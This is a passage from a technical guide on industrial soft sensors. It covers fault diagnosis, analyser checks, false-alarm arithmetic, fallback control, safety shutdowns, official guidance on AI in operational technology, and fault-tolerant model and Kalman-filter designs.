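| Normal | Large | New feed, catalyst or additive | Hidden shift | Stop using the estimate for control, confirm with more samples, then update the model |
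| Normal | Large | Work on the analyser or its sampling line | Analyser fault | Check the analyser before changing the model |
| Normal | Large | Nothing | Hidden shift, analyser fault or altered readings | Stop using the estimate for control, check the analyser, and compare the readings with gauges on the equipment |
| Normal | Small | Anything | No sign of a fault | Continue |

An error counts as large only when the control chart or CUSUM raises an alarm.

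In cause A, the biased thermometer, the plant can identify the faulty sensor from the readings alone and drop it without waiting for the laboratory. In cause B, the new feed, only the laboratory differences are large, and the feed log shows a new delivery. In cause C, the altered readings, again only the laboratory differences are large, but there is no matching record, so an unrecorded feed change would look like an attack.

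Plant records can also suggest the wrong cause. A recent feed change may be a coincidence, because in a plant that changes feed every two days, half of all false alarms will come within 24 hours after a change by chance alone. An empty maintenance log doesn't rule out a sensor fault either, because instruments age even if nobody has worked on them. A review by Thai, Do and colleagues (2025), *Impact of Sensor Degradation on Measurement Uncertainty in Prognostics and Maintenance Decision-Making*, warns that this ageing makes fault detection and maintenance decisions less precise.

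The plant may have to act on SPE before a reference value arrives. When SPE is high across many sensors and the estimate controls the process, it is safer to remove the estimate from the control loop first and restore it if the next samples agree with it.

### When the analyser is wrong

The reference measurement was unreliable at the ethylene plant in Oita, where Showa Denko also ran the gasoline column described earlier. Two linked columns separate ethylene from ethane, and a gas chromatograph measures the ethane left in the product. Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues (2003) explain in *Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring* that the chromatograph sometimes gave incorrect values that disturbed the operation. They built a soft sensor for the ethane concentration and a monitor to indicate when its estimates could be trusted, then used the two together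 to check the chromatograph.

The soft sensor is a PLS model with 17 process variables. It uses each variable's values at 20 times over the past 275 minutes, 340 inputs in total, and combines them into 20 latent variables. The monitor calculates T² and SPE from the same latent variables. Kamohara and colleagues built the model on data from December 2001 to February 2002 and report its results for three other periods totaling about three months.

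The estimate was almost always within 10% of the chromatograph's value. The exception was about 100 hours when the operators changed the operating conditions considerably after a problem in the plant. Both T² and SPE then rose far above their limits, so the monitor gave a correct warning. But the statistics also spiked when the load on the columns increased. In August 2002, T² was high because a better control system had moved the process close to its optimum, though the estimation errors remained small.

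Kamohara and colleagues then set four rules for judging the chromatograph:

| Difference between chromatograph and soft sensor | Operating condition, according to the monitor | Verdict on the chromatograph |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Normal | Good |
| Small | Abnormal | Good, but unclear |
| Large | Normal | Bad |
| Large | Abnormal | Good |

These rules correct the common habit of attributing every disagreement to the soft sensor, but they can also identify the wrong device as faulty. They treat a large difference under normal conditions as proof of a faulty chromatograph, which assumes that the soft sensor is accurate whenever the readings look normal. A hidden shift such as cause B makes the soft sensor inaccurate while the readings still look normal, and the rules would then attribute the error to a working chromatograph. The decision table therefore includes feed records and leaves the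 cause undetermined when there are none.

Rating the chromatograph "good" when the difference is large under abnormal conditions is also too generous. Abnormal conditions make the soft sensor unreliable but give no information about the chromatograph, so both could be wrong. The paper contains no example of an actual chromatograph fault, so its evidence supports the monitor much better than it supports the rules.

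A direct check is more reliable than any of these inferences. Technicians can feed the analyser a calibration gas of known composition, but if they inject it at the instrument, the test won't detect a blocked or leaking sampling line upstream. Sending a separate sample to the laboratory tests the whole chain, but one sample is rarely enough because both measurements have random error. If the analyser and the laboratory each have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.28, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.40. Detecting an analyser bias of 0.5 at three standard errors then requires six pairs of results.

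### How many alarms are false

A monitor that checks once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day, so a 99% limit gives about 14 false alarms a day for each estimator. If the process has one fault a month and the monitor raises one alarm for it, only one alarm in 433 is real.

At this rate of checking, the rule of three in a row would give about one false alarm in two years if the readings were independent. Correlated plant readings give far more. Let r be the chance that a reading above the limit is followed by another. New episodes then begin at a rate of 0.01(1 − r) per check, and a fraction r² of them last for at least three checks, so

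confirmed false alarms per check = 0.01·(1 − r)·r².

| Chance r that the next reading is also above the limit | Episodes above the limit | False alarms after three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 14 a day | One in two years |
| 0.1 | 13 a day | One in 8 days |
| 0.5 | 7 a day | 1.8 a day |
| 0.9 | 1.4 a day | 1.2 a day |

At r = 0.5, false alarms are more than a thousand times as frequent as they would be if readings were independent. Spacing the checks further apart than the disturbances last restores most of the benefit. If disturbances fade within half an hour, checks every 30 minutes are nearly independent, and even a 95% limit gives only about one false alarm every six months, but a fault then takes at least an hour to confirm.

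Before switching on the alarm, the engineer should run the monitor over several months of normal records and count how often the alarm would have sounded. The limits used at the ethylene plant suggest how unreliable theoretical limits can be. For 20 independent, normally distributed latent variables, the theoretical 99% limit for T² is 38, but Kamohara and colleagues used 200 at the plant.

False alarms can also hide real ones. Kano and Ogawa recall the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven in 1994, which injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage. British safety investigators found that there were too many alarms, poorly prioritised, and that the control room displays didn't help operators understand what was happening. An estimator's alarm should therefore come with an instruction, such as "take a sample" or "switch to the backup". Messages that require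 no action from operators should go in a log for engineers.

### What to use while the estimate is out of service

Holding the last good value is the simplest fallback, but it doesn't remain useful for long. Suppose the composition has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 from one minute to the next. After k minutes, a held value has a typical error of

√(2·(1 − 0.99ᵏ)).

This is 0.44 after ten minutes and 0.95 after an hour. After 69 minutes, the long-run average composition is a better guess than the held value. The held value must also date from before the fault, not just before the alarm. The method therefore works for a sensor that suddenly goes dead but is useless for a hidden shift that the laboratory took four days to detect.

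A held value can also cause the controller to act wrongly. Most controllers add up past deviations from the target, so they keep moving the valve as long as the held value differs from the target. Operators therefore need to freeze the controller's output as well.

A simpler backup model can work for longer if it doesn't rely on whatever failed. In cause A, the average of the two healthy thermometers has a typical error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for all three. In cause B, that average is as wrong as the main estimate.

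A wider operating margin protects the product while the estimate is less certain. To keep the composition below a limit 99% of the time, the plant has to aim 2.33 standard deviations of the estimation error below it. That margin is 0.27 in normal operation and 1.02 when a value is held for ten minutes. If the normal estimate might also be biased by 0.5 in either direction, the margin becomes 0.77. A wider margin costs money. The ethylene plant, for example, operates most cheaply when the ethane concentration is at its upper limit.

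The last fallback is manual control, with operators setting the valves from laboratory results and the instruments they still trust. This requires enough trained people. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (cited by an industry coalition, as reported in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, 2026). The survey concerns manual operation in general, and running one column by hand is a much smaller task. Still, a plant that plans to rely on manual control for a week while it collects laboratory samples should first test whether it can.

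### Returning the estimator to service

Engineers should identify and fix the cause of an alarm, and record the fix, before restarting the estimator. It isn't enough that the alarm has stopped, because SPE returns to normal when a controller settles or a feed runs out, even if nobody has found the cause. If engineers have changed the model, they also need to repeat the tests with withheld regimes and injected faults, because the new version may be sensitive to different sensors.

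The estimator should then run alongside the process without controlling it, while the laboratory checks its values. If six new differences average zero and have the usual random error of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval for any remaining bias is ±0.24. That rules out a bias of 0.5, but six samples provide little information about occasional large errors. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of estimates are within tolerance, the plant needs 29 independent samples, all within tolerance. For 95% of estimates it needs 59, or about two months of daily samples.

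The samples should cover high and low loads and any conditions similar to those in which the estimator failed. A month of steady operation at one load would provide enough samples but little information about how the estimator will perform when the load next changes.

The restart can disturb the process. A recursive filter needs a new starting value because the bad readings may still affect its estimate. The controller should start from the current valve position so that the valve doesn't jump. The limit for returning the estimator to control should be stricter than the limit for removing it. With a single limit, an estimator close to it would repeatedly switch in and out of control.

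### Why protective shutdowns need their own sensors

A protective shutdown stops the process before it can injure people or damage equipment. It has to work even when the estimator is wrong, so it needs a separate sensor. Suppose the measurement used for control has a 1% chance of failing dangerously in a year, and the shutdown's sensor has a 1% chance of being out of order when needed. If the failures are independent, both occur about once in 10,000 years. If control and shutdown share one sensor, a single fault disables both, about once in 100 years. Two sensors on the same pipe connection may be little better than one, since a blockage can affect both.

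Misleading level readings contributed to two accidents in 2005. Neither involved a learned estimator, so they are evidence about instruments and shutdowns rather than machine learning.

On 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England when the tank's level gauge stuck. According to the British regulators' report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the control room's level alarms used the same gauge, so none of them sounded. An independent high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that kept its test lever in the right position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and nobody had established why.

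On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower during start-up. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report (2007), the level transmitter covered only about the bottom 9 feet of the tower. When the liquid was about 158 feet deep, the transmitter showed about 8 feet and falling. The reading fell because the transmitter measured the buoyancy of a submerged body, and the liquid became less dense as it warmed. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid escaped from the unit and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

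At both sites, comparing the flow in with the flow out would have contradicted the level reading. An estimator that makes this comparison could give an early warning, but it would still depend on flow meters and a model, which can fail. A separate device isn't enough by itself either, since both sites had one that failed when it was needed. Staff therefore have to test the shutdown's sensor regularly.

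### Official guidance on drift, fallback and oversight

The most detailed official text is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and focuses on machine learning and language models, but plants may also apply it to traditional statistical models, which would include most soft sensors in service.

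CISA warns that a model can drift, losing accuracy when its input differs from its training data or when the production process changes. It asks operators to list their AI components, log their inputs and outputs, define limits for safe behaviour and watch for breaches. It also says operators should know how many false alarms to expect relative to real events. The guidance gives no numerical limits and doesn't explain how to check a model when reference values arrive late.

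CISA asks for fallback mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control, triggered when performance or safety falls below set thresholds. Plants' safety and incident procedures should cover AI failures and ways to bypass or replace the AI system. CISA also warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills operators need for manual control.

The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. It leaves humans responsible for functional safety and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

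CISA advises operators to keep refining their models with new plant data. In a plant with an unreliable analyser, however, a model will learn the analyser's errors unless someone checks the data first. Refining a frozen model also requires a new approval.

Later US texts add few specifics so far. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a planned National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) profile for critical infrastructure. Its examples of trustworthy features include monitoring for conditions outside a system's "verified regions of validity" and systems that degrade gracefully while alerting human supervisors. These closely match what a soft sensor needs, but the document is a concept note and sets no requirements.

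NIST is also revising its main security guide for industrial systems. An earlier call for comments proposed new or expanded guidance on AI and machine learning, but the September announcement of the draft, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), doesn't mention AI in its list of changes. Comments are open until 30 November 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the US National Security Agency has published advice on "zero trust", in which a network continuously verifies its users, devices and communications. That could help against an intruder who sends false readings, but a genuine thermometer with a bias would pass every identity check.

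## Keeping soft sensors accurate when some inputs fail

When a thermometer fails, a soft sensor that uses its readings may have to keep working for days until technicians can replace it. Engineers can set up the system to detect the bad readings and then remove them or reconstruct them from other sensors. They can also train a model that tolerates bad inputs without identifying them. Detection usually gives the smaller error once the faulty sensor has been identified. A tolerant model works from the first bad reading, but it is usually somewhat less accurate than an ordinary model when every sensor works.

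### Filling in a reading that has been removed

Most soft sensors can't skip an input, because the model expects a number in every position. Imputation supplies one. The simplest method fills the gap with the sensor's average over the training records. A better one predicts the missing reading from the others,

x̂₁ = μ₁ + a₂(x₂ − μ₂) + a₃(x₃ − μ₃) + …,

where μᵢ is the average of sensor i and the engineer fits the weights a on healthy records.

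For the three thermometers, both weights are 0.49, so the replacement for thermometer 1 is almost exactly the average of the other two. The estimate then has a root mean squared error of 0.14, the same as that of a model fitted without thermometer 1. For any linear model fitted by least squares, replacing a missing input with its best linear prediction from the others gives the same estimate as refitting the model without that input.

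Filling in the long-run average works much worse here. The estimate becomes (0 + x₂ + x₃)/3, which is two thirds of the true composition. When the composition is 1.5, the estimate is 0.5 too low, as large an error as the broken thermometer caused. The typical error over all compositions is 0.35. Leaving a biased thermometer in gives a smaller typical error unless the bias exceeds about 0.98.

Filling in a missing input with a good prediction can still bias a nonlinear model's estimate. Suppose the model's estimate is x₁², x₁ is missing, and the other sensors show that it is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Filling in the average, 2, gives an estimate of 4, but the average of the two possible estimates, 1 and 9, is 5. The engineer can avoid this error by running the model on several plausible values of x₁ and averaging the results.

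### Using the median of the three thermometers

The plant can replace the mean of the three thermometers with their median, the middle value. A single reading that is far too high then can't pull the estimate up with it, and the plant doesn't need an alarm to detect the fault first.

In cause A, thermometer 1 reads 1.5 too high and is almost always the highest of the three, so the median is the higher of the two healthy readings. The higher of two independent normal errors with standard deviation σ averages σ/√π, so for σ = 0.2 the median reads 0.11 too high on average. The mean would read 0.5 too high on average.

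| Bias in one thermometer | Average error of the mean | Average error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.11 |

The median's average error stays at 0.11 however large the bias is. The median hardly helps when the bias is small, because the biased thermometer then often gives the middle reading.

However, the median is noisier than the mean in normal operation. The median of three normal readings has a standard deviation of 0.670σ, against 0.577σ for the mean, so the random error rises by 16%, from 0.115 to 0.134. The next table combines random error and bias.

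| Method | Typical error, all healthy | Typical error in cause A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all three | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Median of all three | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Mean, with thermometer 1 dropped after the alarm | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Mean, with thermometer 1 replaced by its long-run average | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Dropping the faulty sensor works best, but a plant can do so only after the monitor has identified it. Cause A takes three readings to confirm under the rule described earlier, so the delay is unimportant. A bias of 0.5 takes about 130 readings to confirm, and using the median during that time reduces the average error from 0.17 to 0.11. A plant can use the median until the monitor identifies the faulty sensor, then average the other two.

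The median becomes unreliable when two of the three thermometers are faulty. If two read 1.5 too high, the median is the lower of those two readings, and its average error is 1.39, compared with 1.0 for the mean. The median also doesn't help with causes B and C, where the three thermometers agree. It requires several sensors that measure the same quantity, or whose readings the plant can convert to the same scale. Many soft sensors combine a flow, a pressure and a temperature, which have no meaningful median.

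### Training with masked or corrupted sensors

An engineer can prepare a soft sensor for failed inputs by masking some of them during training. In each training record, masking replaces the readings of randomly chosen sensors with those sensors' averages and leaves the target unchanged, so the model has to learn to estimate the target from the remaining sensors.

A linear estimator with one fixed set of weights can't be accurate both when all three thermometers work and when one is masked. If an engineer trains it by choosing the surviving sensors at random each time from the seven possible combinations, the best weight for each thermometer is 0.49. The estimate is then 0.98 times the true composition with one thermometer masked, but 1.47 times with all three working.

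The remedy is to give the model a list of the masked sensors as an extra input, so it can learn to divide by the number of working thermometers. Without the list, the model can't distinguish a masked sensor, whose reading has been replaced by its average, from a healthy one that happens to read its average. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) uses this method for optical force sensors in a surgical robot, which have eight channels, two on each of four fibres. Training masks both random channels and whole pairs, because a broken fibre disables both of its channels. In a plant, a fault detector has to supply the list.

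Corrupted training instead leaves false readings in the records. Adding independent noise with standard deviation s to every input of a linear model increases the expected squared error by

s²·(w₁² + w₂² + …),

so training favours small, evenly spread weights. The earlier estimator 5x₁ − 4x₂ would incur a penalty of 41s², compared with 0.5s² for the average of the two thermometers. Fault-injected training can thus remove the most dangerous models even when ordinary accuracy can't tell them apart. It doesn't make a linear model ignore a bad sensor, though.

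### Why a robust loss doesn't protect live inputs

Robust loss functions solve a different problem. Training normally minimises squared errors, so one wildly wrong laboratory value can distort the whole model. The Huber loss grows more slowly for large errors:

L(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ|r| − δ²/2 otherwise,

where r is the difference between target and estimate. Suppose a plant has eleven laboratory values for one operating condition, ten of them 0 and one entered by mistake as 11. Squared error gives an estimate of 1. The Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 0.1.

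Training with a Huber loss protects the model from outliers in its training targets. The loss is computed only during training, so a faulty live reading passes through the same fixed weights as a healthy one. A thermometer average trained with a Huber loss on healthy records is still 0.5 too high in cause A. The Huber loss also gives little protection from extreme inputs in the training records, because one such record can pull the fitted line so close that its error becomes small.

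The median is related to robust losses because it minimises the sum of absolute distances to the three readings. It protects against faults during operation because the plant recomputes it from each new set of readings.

### What tolerance costs on healthy data

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) compared these strategies on nine data sets from six fields, including a simulated chemical plant, batteries and racing cars. Each test gave one sensor one of ten kinds of fault, such as bias, drift, noise, wrong scale or a stuck reading, at one of 20 severities up to three standard deviations. Cause A is near the middle of that range.

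The researchers trained a transformer normally and in three fault-tolerant ways. Adversarial training adds small changes to the inputs, chosen to cause the largest error. Random masking hides whole sensors. Fault pretraining first teaches the network to reconstruct masked, biased or noisy readings, then trains the soft sensor on top of that network. The table shows average errors across the data sets, scaled so that the ordinary transformer's error with healthy sensors is 1. The last two rows are tree models without special training.

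| Model | Healthy sensors | One undetected fault | Faulty reading replaced by its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Adversarial training | 1.33 | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| Random masking | 1.27 | 1.88 | 1.31 |
| Fault pretraining | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| XGBoost | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| CatBoost | 0.98 | 1.35 | 1.46 |

All three methods made the transformer 20% to 33% less accurate when sensors were healthy. Adversarial training barely reduced the absolute error when sensors failed. Brandt and colleagues rank it as the most robust method because it has the lowest ratio of error with faulty sensors to error with healthy ones, but much of that advantage comes from its higher error with healthy sensors.

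Masking works very well if a detector finds the fault and badly if it doesn't, because the masked model was trained to handle missing sensors, not biased or noisy ones. Even with perfect detection, on these averages its overall error is lower than the ordinary transformer's only if some sensor is faulty at least about 40% of the time. A plant could instead keep both models and switch to the masked one after an alarm. Masking fewer sensors during training might also reduce the accuracy lost when all sensors work. The researchers hid about half of all sensors in each training record without tuning that proportion, although the test removed only one.

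Replacing the faulty reading with the sensor's average didn't help the ordinary transformer and made the tree models worse. That agrees with the thermometer calculation, in which a moderate bias does less damage than a missing sensor. The benchmark didn't include reconstructing the reading from the other sensors, which a plant with redundant instruments would normally do, so its results understate the benefit of detecting and replacing faulty readings.

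CatBoost had a lower error than every version of the transformer except in the last column, where the version trained with masking had a lower error. An engineer should therefore try a tree model before any special training. These figures are averages, though, and results varied widely between datasets. On heart-rate data, a convolutional network had less than half of CatBoost's error under faults.

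### Correcting readings before the model uses them

*LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) presents MCC, a more careful method of detection and replacement. MCC predicts each sensor's reading from up to six combinations of other sensors and recent times, never from that sensor's own reading. Before deployment, a large language model helps choose suitable sensors by interpreting the plant's variable descriptions. Unlike correlations, these descriptions might reveal that two sensors share an instrument and so may agree perfectly even when both are wrong.

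During operation, MCC measures how far each reading is from its prediction, in units of the usual discrepancy, and weights the result by how reliable the prediction is. It then subtracts the median value for the other sensors. If the result exceeds 95% of those seen on healthy data, MCC moves the reading towards the prediction:

corrected reading = (1 − ηa)·x + ηa·x*.

Here x* is the prediction, a rises from 0 to 1 as the discrepancy becomes rarer, and η = 1/(1 + s), where s is the prediction's typical error on healthy data.

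If each thermometer's predicted reading is the average of the other two, the discrepancies in cause A are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Subtracting the median of the other two discrepancies from each one gives 0.75 for thermometer 1 and −0.375 for each healthy thermometer, so MCC corrects only the faulty one. With η at 0.86, about 14% of the bias remains and the estimate is 0.07 too high.

Zong and colleagues tested eight networks on ladle heating in a steelworks, the thickener described earlier and simulated penicillin batches. They injected bias, drift, scaling errors, spikes, missing values and a simultaneous shift in all the sensors. MCC reduced the mean absolute error by 80% on average. For a transformer on the penicillin data, the error fell from 2.94 to 0.66.

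The comparison with simpler versions of the method is more informative than the average. On the same penicillin test, replacing readings outright with their predicted values gave an error of 1.99, correcting whenever the raw discrepancy was large gave 1.33, and choosing the reference sensors by correlation gave 1.27. On the thickener, however, outright replacement reduced the transformer's error from 0.0100 to 0.0024, nearly as low as the full method's 0.0022. Outright replacement may be enough for a process with few sensors.

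MCC also reduced the error in tests without injected faults, by 31% on average and by more than half for the penicillin transformer. Many of those batches ran under unfamiliar control or had process faults, so part of the gain probably comes from pulling unusual inputs back towards the training data. Pulling inputs back this way can't recover information the sensors never captured, and R² was about 0.2 with or without MCC on the thickener tests that included hidden changes.

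Because MCC subtracts the median, by design it does not correct a shift that all the variables share. When all 22 correctable penicillin variables shifted together, MCC treated the shift as a change in the process and left the volume reading it was monitoring uncorrected. It would treat an intruder's changes to every reading, as in cause C, the same way.

### Adversarial examples in place of fault records

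Three other designs are meant to make the soft sensor itself tolerate faulty inputs. Because no plant has records of every possible fault, Ding, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *A zero-shot soft sensor modeling approach using adversarial learning*, train only on healthy data and use adversarial examples, which are readings with adversarial perturbations, in place of faulty readings. "Zero-shot" means that the model is not exposed to any real fault before it is in use. A two-stage recurrent network that accounts for uncertainty learns to adapt to the altered inputs.

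Despite its similar name, this approach differs from adversarial learning of features that stay the same under faults. *Remaining Useful Life Prediction With Partial Sensor Malfunctions Using Deep Adversarial Networks* (2023) uses the latter to extract features common to different sensors when estimating how long a machine will last.

Training on adversarial examples only partly prepares a model for a broken thermometer. If the training allows a small change in every sensor at once, the most error those changes can add to a linear model's estimate depends on the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 both for the average of three thermometers and for thermometer 1 alone, so this kind of training does not favor the average. Yet a bias in thermometer 1 adds three times as much error when the model uses that thermometer alone as when it averages all three.

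Ding and colleagues tested their network on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and a real multiphase flow process. In the public abstract, they report that faults don't significantly degrade the network's accuracy, but they give no error figures, fault types or baselines.

### Optimising for the worst group of faults

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Soft Sensor Modeling Based on a Two-Dimensional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do use fault records. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a common fault dominates and a rare one hardly counts. Their method, 2D-GDRO, minimises the error under the least favourable mixture of faults. An objective that matches their description is

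min over θ, max over q and p, of Σ_g q_g Σ_i p_gi·(y_gi − f_θ(x_gi))².

Here g indexes the groups of faults, i indexes the records in a group, and θ denotes the model's parameters. The weights q are non-negative and add up to 1 over the groups, and the weights p do the same within each group. The "two dimensions" are the groups and the records within them. The weights p need a limit so that a single record, which might be a measurement error, can't receive all the weight in its group.

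Training alternates between three steps. In their usual forms, they are

- gradient descent on θ, using small batches of records
- multiplying each q_g by exp(η·L_g), where L_g is the group's error and η here is a step size, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1
- setting each p_gi in proportion to exp(ℓ_gi/τ), where ℓ_gi is the record's squared error and τ controls how strongly the worst records dominate.

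If two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 1 and 4, a step size of 0.5 changes their weights to 0.18 and 0.82, so training then puts more weight on the faults where the model's error is largest.

This works less well when a new fault differs from all the recorded ones. Suppose the plant has records of thermometers 1 and 2 each reading 1.5 too high, but none of thermometer 3 failing. Among weighted averages whose weights add up to 1, the one with the smallest error on the worse of the two known faults gives thermometers 1 and 2 a weight of 0.03 each and thermometer 3 a weight of 0.94. If thermometer 3 then develops the same bias, the estimate is 1.4 too high, almost three times the error of the plain average. Reweighting the records wouldn't prevent this, because none of them includes a failure of thermometer 3.

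Zhang and colleagues recognise that a limited set of known faults restricts what the worst-case mixture can represent, so they add the record-level weights to widen it. They report that their method has better average accuracy than other training frameworks under new fault conditions, on both Tennessee Eastman and a real three-phase flow facility. The public abstract omits the names of those frameworks, the errors and, most importantly, how different the "new" faults were from the training faults.

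### Changing what abnormal sensors pass on

A graph neural network represents each sensor as a node and passes information between connected nodes, so one faulty sensor can corrupt the values at other nodes. For example, if the nodes for three thermometers each average all three readings, one round of exchange turns 1.5, 0 and 0 into 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The values passed to later layers no longer show which thermometer was wrong.

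*Addressing sensor degradation* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents RIFTG, a graph network designed to prevent this. It combines three graphs of the relations between sensors. The first represents long-term relations using copulas, which describe how variables depend on each other separately from their individual distributions. The second tracks short-term changes, and the third is meant to remain valid when faults occur. An attention mechanism weights the three graphs.

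RIFTG then labels each node normal or abnormal, and uses different functions for what abnormal nodes send and how they update. In the thermometer example, an ideal version would ignore thermometer 1 and give every node the value 0. If it wrongly labelled thermometer 2 as abnormal and ignored it, every node would get 0.75, which is worse than no correction. So RIFTG still depends on identifying the faulty sensor correctly, although it does this inside the network.

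The abstract reports that RIFTG outperformed leading fault-tolerant soft sensors on two public industrial data sets, but it doesn't name the data sets or the baselines, or give any error figures. The full paper is under embargo in Hong Kong Polytechnic University's repository.

### How far the tests resemble a plant

Good performance on Tennessee Eastman is weak evidence of fault tolerance by itself. In the benchmark by Brandt and colleagues, the average fault on this simulator raised the error of six of the nine models by 1% or less, probably because the models had little accuracy to lose. Even with healthy sensors, the best model's error was 76% of the error from a constant guess. On the battery data, the same faults at least doubled every model's error. The papers on adversarial examples and 2D-GDRO may have estimated a different Tennessee Eastman variable, but they should still report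 how much accuracy their models lose when a sensor's readings are missing entirely.

Their other test bed is probably the multiphase flow facility at Cranfield in England. Tew, Li and colleagues (2025) describe its data in *KANS*. The data cover 20 settings of air and water flow, recorded once a second. Three of the flow meters each supply a flow rate, a density and a temperature, and one pressure input is the difference between two others. A failing instrument could therefore corrupt two or three inputs together, which a test that alters one input at a time would miss.

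Few tests cover simultaneous faults. The nine-data-set benchmark alters one sensor at a time, and MCC's tests alter either selected sensors or all of them. An older paper on combining sensors, *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019), includes a useful harder test in which more sensors fail than during training, but it replaces the failed sensors' readings with pure noise, which is easier to recognise than a plausible bias. Xue, Feng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Research on Anomaly Data Preprocessing Technology for Deep Learning Soft Sensor Models* that most methods address only one type of anomaly, although missing values and sensor faults occur together in plants.

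Both the benchmark and the MCC tests inject faults into stored readings, so no controller reacts to the faults. The public abstracts of the other three designs don't report how much accuracy is lost on healthy data or how the design compares with detecting and replacing the bad reading. An engineer considering one of these designs can measure both by running it alongside the plant's existing model, which would receive a reconstruction of the faulty input from the other sensors after a realistic detection delay.

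## Recursive filters with learned parts under outliers and changed dynamics

A recursive filter builds each estimate on the previous one, so one bad reading can spoil several later estimates. An engineer can use the innovation, the gap between a reading and the filter's prediction of it, to limit the influence of readings that look wrong. But a reading can look wrong either because the sensor has failed or because the process has changed.

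### How the Kalman filter predicts and corrects

The Kalman filter keeps two numbers, the estimate ŷ and the variance P of its error. The simplest process model is a random walk, in which the true value changes at each step by a random amount with variance Q. If the sensor reads the true value with an error of variance R, each step of the filter is

prediction: ŷ⁻ = ŷ(t−1), P⁻ = P(t−1) + Q
innovation: v = x(t) − ŷ⁻, with variance S = P⁻ + R
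gain: K = P⁻/S
correction: ŷ(t) = ŷ⁻ + K·v, P(t) = (1 − K)·P⁻

Each prediction adds uncertainty, and each reading removes some. With Q = 0.5 and R = 1, the filter settles at P⁻ = 1, S = 2, K = 0.5 and P = 0.5, so each correction then moves the estimate halfway to the reading.

The variances depend only on Q and R, not on the readings. P therefore stays at 0.5 even if the sensor fails, so a small P is not evidence that the filter is accurate.

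With several unknown quantities, matrices replace these numbers. For nonlinear processes, the extended Kalman filter uses a straight-line approximation of the model around the current estimate. The unscented Kalman filter instead passes a few chosen points through the model and calculates the new mean and variance from the results.

### Outliers and real jumps

Suppose one reading is 10 too high and the filter's gain is 0.5. The reading moves the estimate by 5. The error then halves with each healthy reading, so it is about 0.6 after three more readings.

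Huber weighting limits how far an outlier can move the estimate. It divides the innovation by its standard deviation, r = v/√S, and multiplies the correction by 1.345/|r| whenever |r| exceeds 1.345. Here r is 7.07 and the weight is 0.19, so the estimate moves by only 0.95, which is the most any reading can move it. The weighting also slightly weakens the correction for the 18% of healthy readings that exceed the threshold.

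A gate rejects suspicious readings completely. A 99% gate ignores any reading for which v²/S exceeds 6.63, which here means an innovation beyond ±3.64, so the false reading has no effect.

Now suppose that the process has jumped by 10 and the sensor is right. The gate rejects the first correct readings, but with each rejection the filter adds another 0.5 to P⁻, which slowly widens the gate. After 27 rejections, S reaches 15.5, the gate reaches ±10.1, and the filter accepts the next reading. With a fixed gain and a fixed gate, the filter would never reach the new level.

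| Filter | Error after one false reading of +10 | Error after two in a row | Readings until the error is below 1 after a real jump of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Huber weighting | 0.95 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 99% gate | 0 | 0 | 28 |

These figures leave out random noise and keep the Huber filter's gain at 0.5. Making the filter more robust to outliers slows its response to real change, because the first few readings after a jump are identical to those from a faulty sensor. No threshold avoids this tradeoff, so an engineer has to choose one based on which event is more common and which does more harm.

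One compromise is to restart the filter from the latest readings after it rejects three in a row on the same side of its prediction. The filter then follows a real jump after three readings instead of 28, but it also follows a sensor that has developed a lasting bias. Readings from a second sensor can distinguish a real jump from a bias.

A gate also does little against slow faults. If the sensor drifts by 1 per reading, the innovation settles at 2 on average, so most readings pass the gate and the estimate follows the faulty sensor indefinitely. A CUSUM on the innovations would detect the drift much sooner, but it would also respond to a real trend.

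### What training can replace

Engineers can learn the process model, the noise variances or the gain from past records, and each choice makes the filter vulnerable to a different change.

| Learned part | Change that makes it wrong | Effect in the scalar example |
|---|---|---|
| Process model | New feed, fouling, different control | An unmodelled rise of 1 per step leaves the estimate 1 too low |
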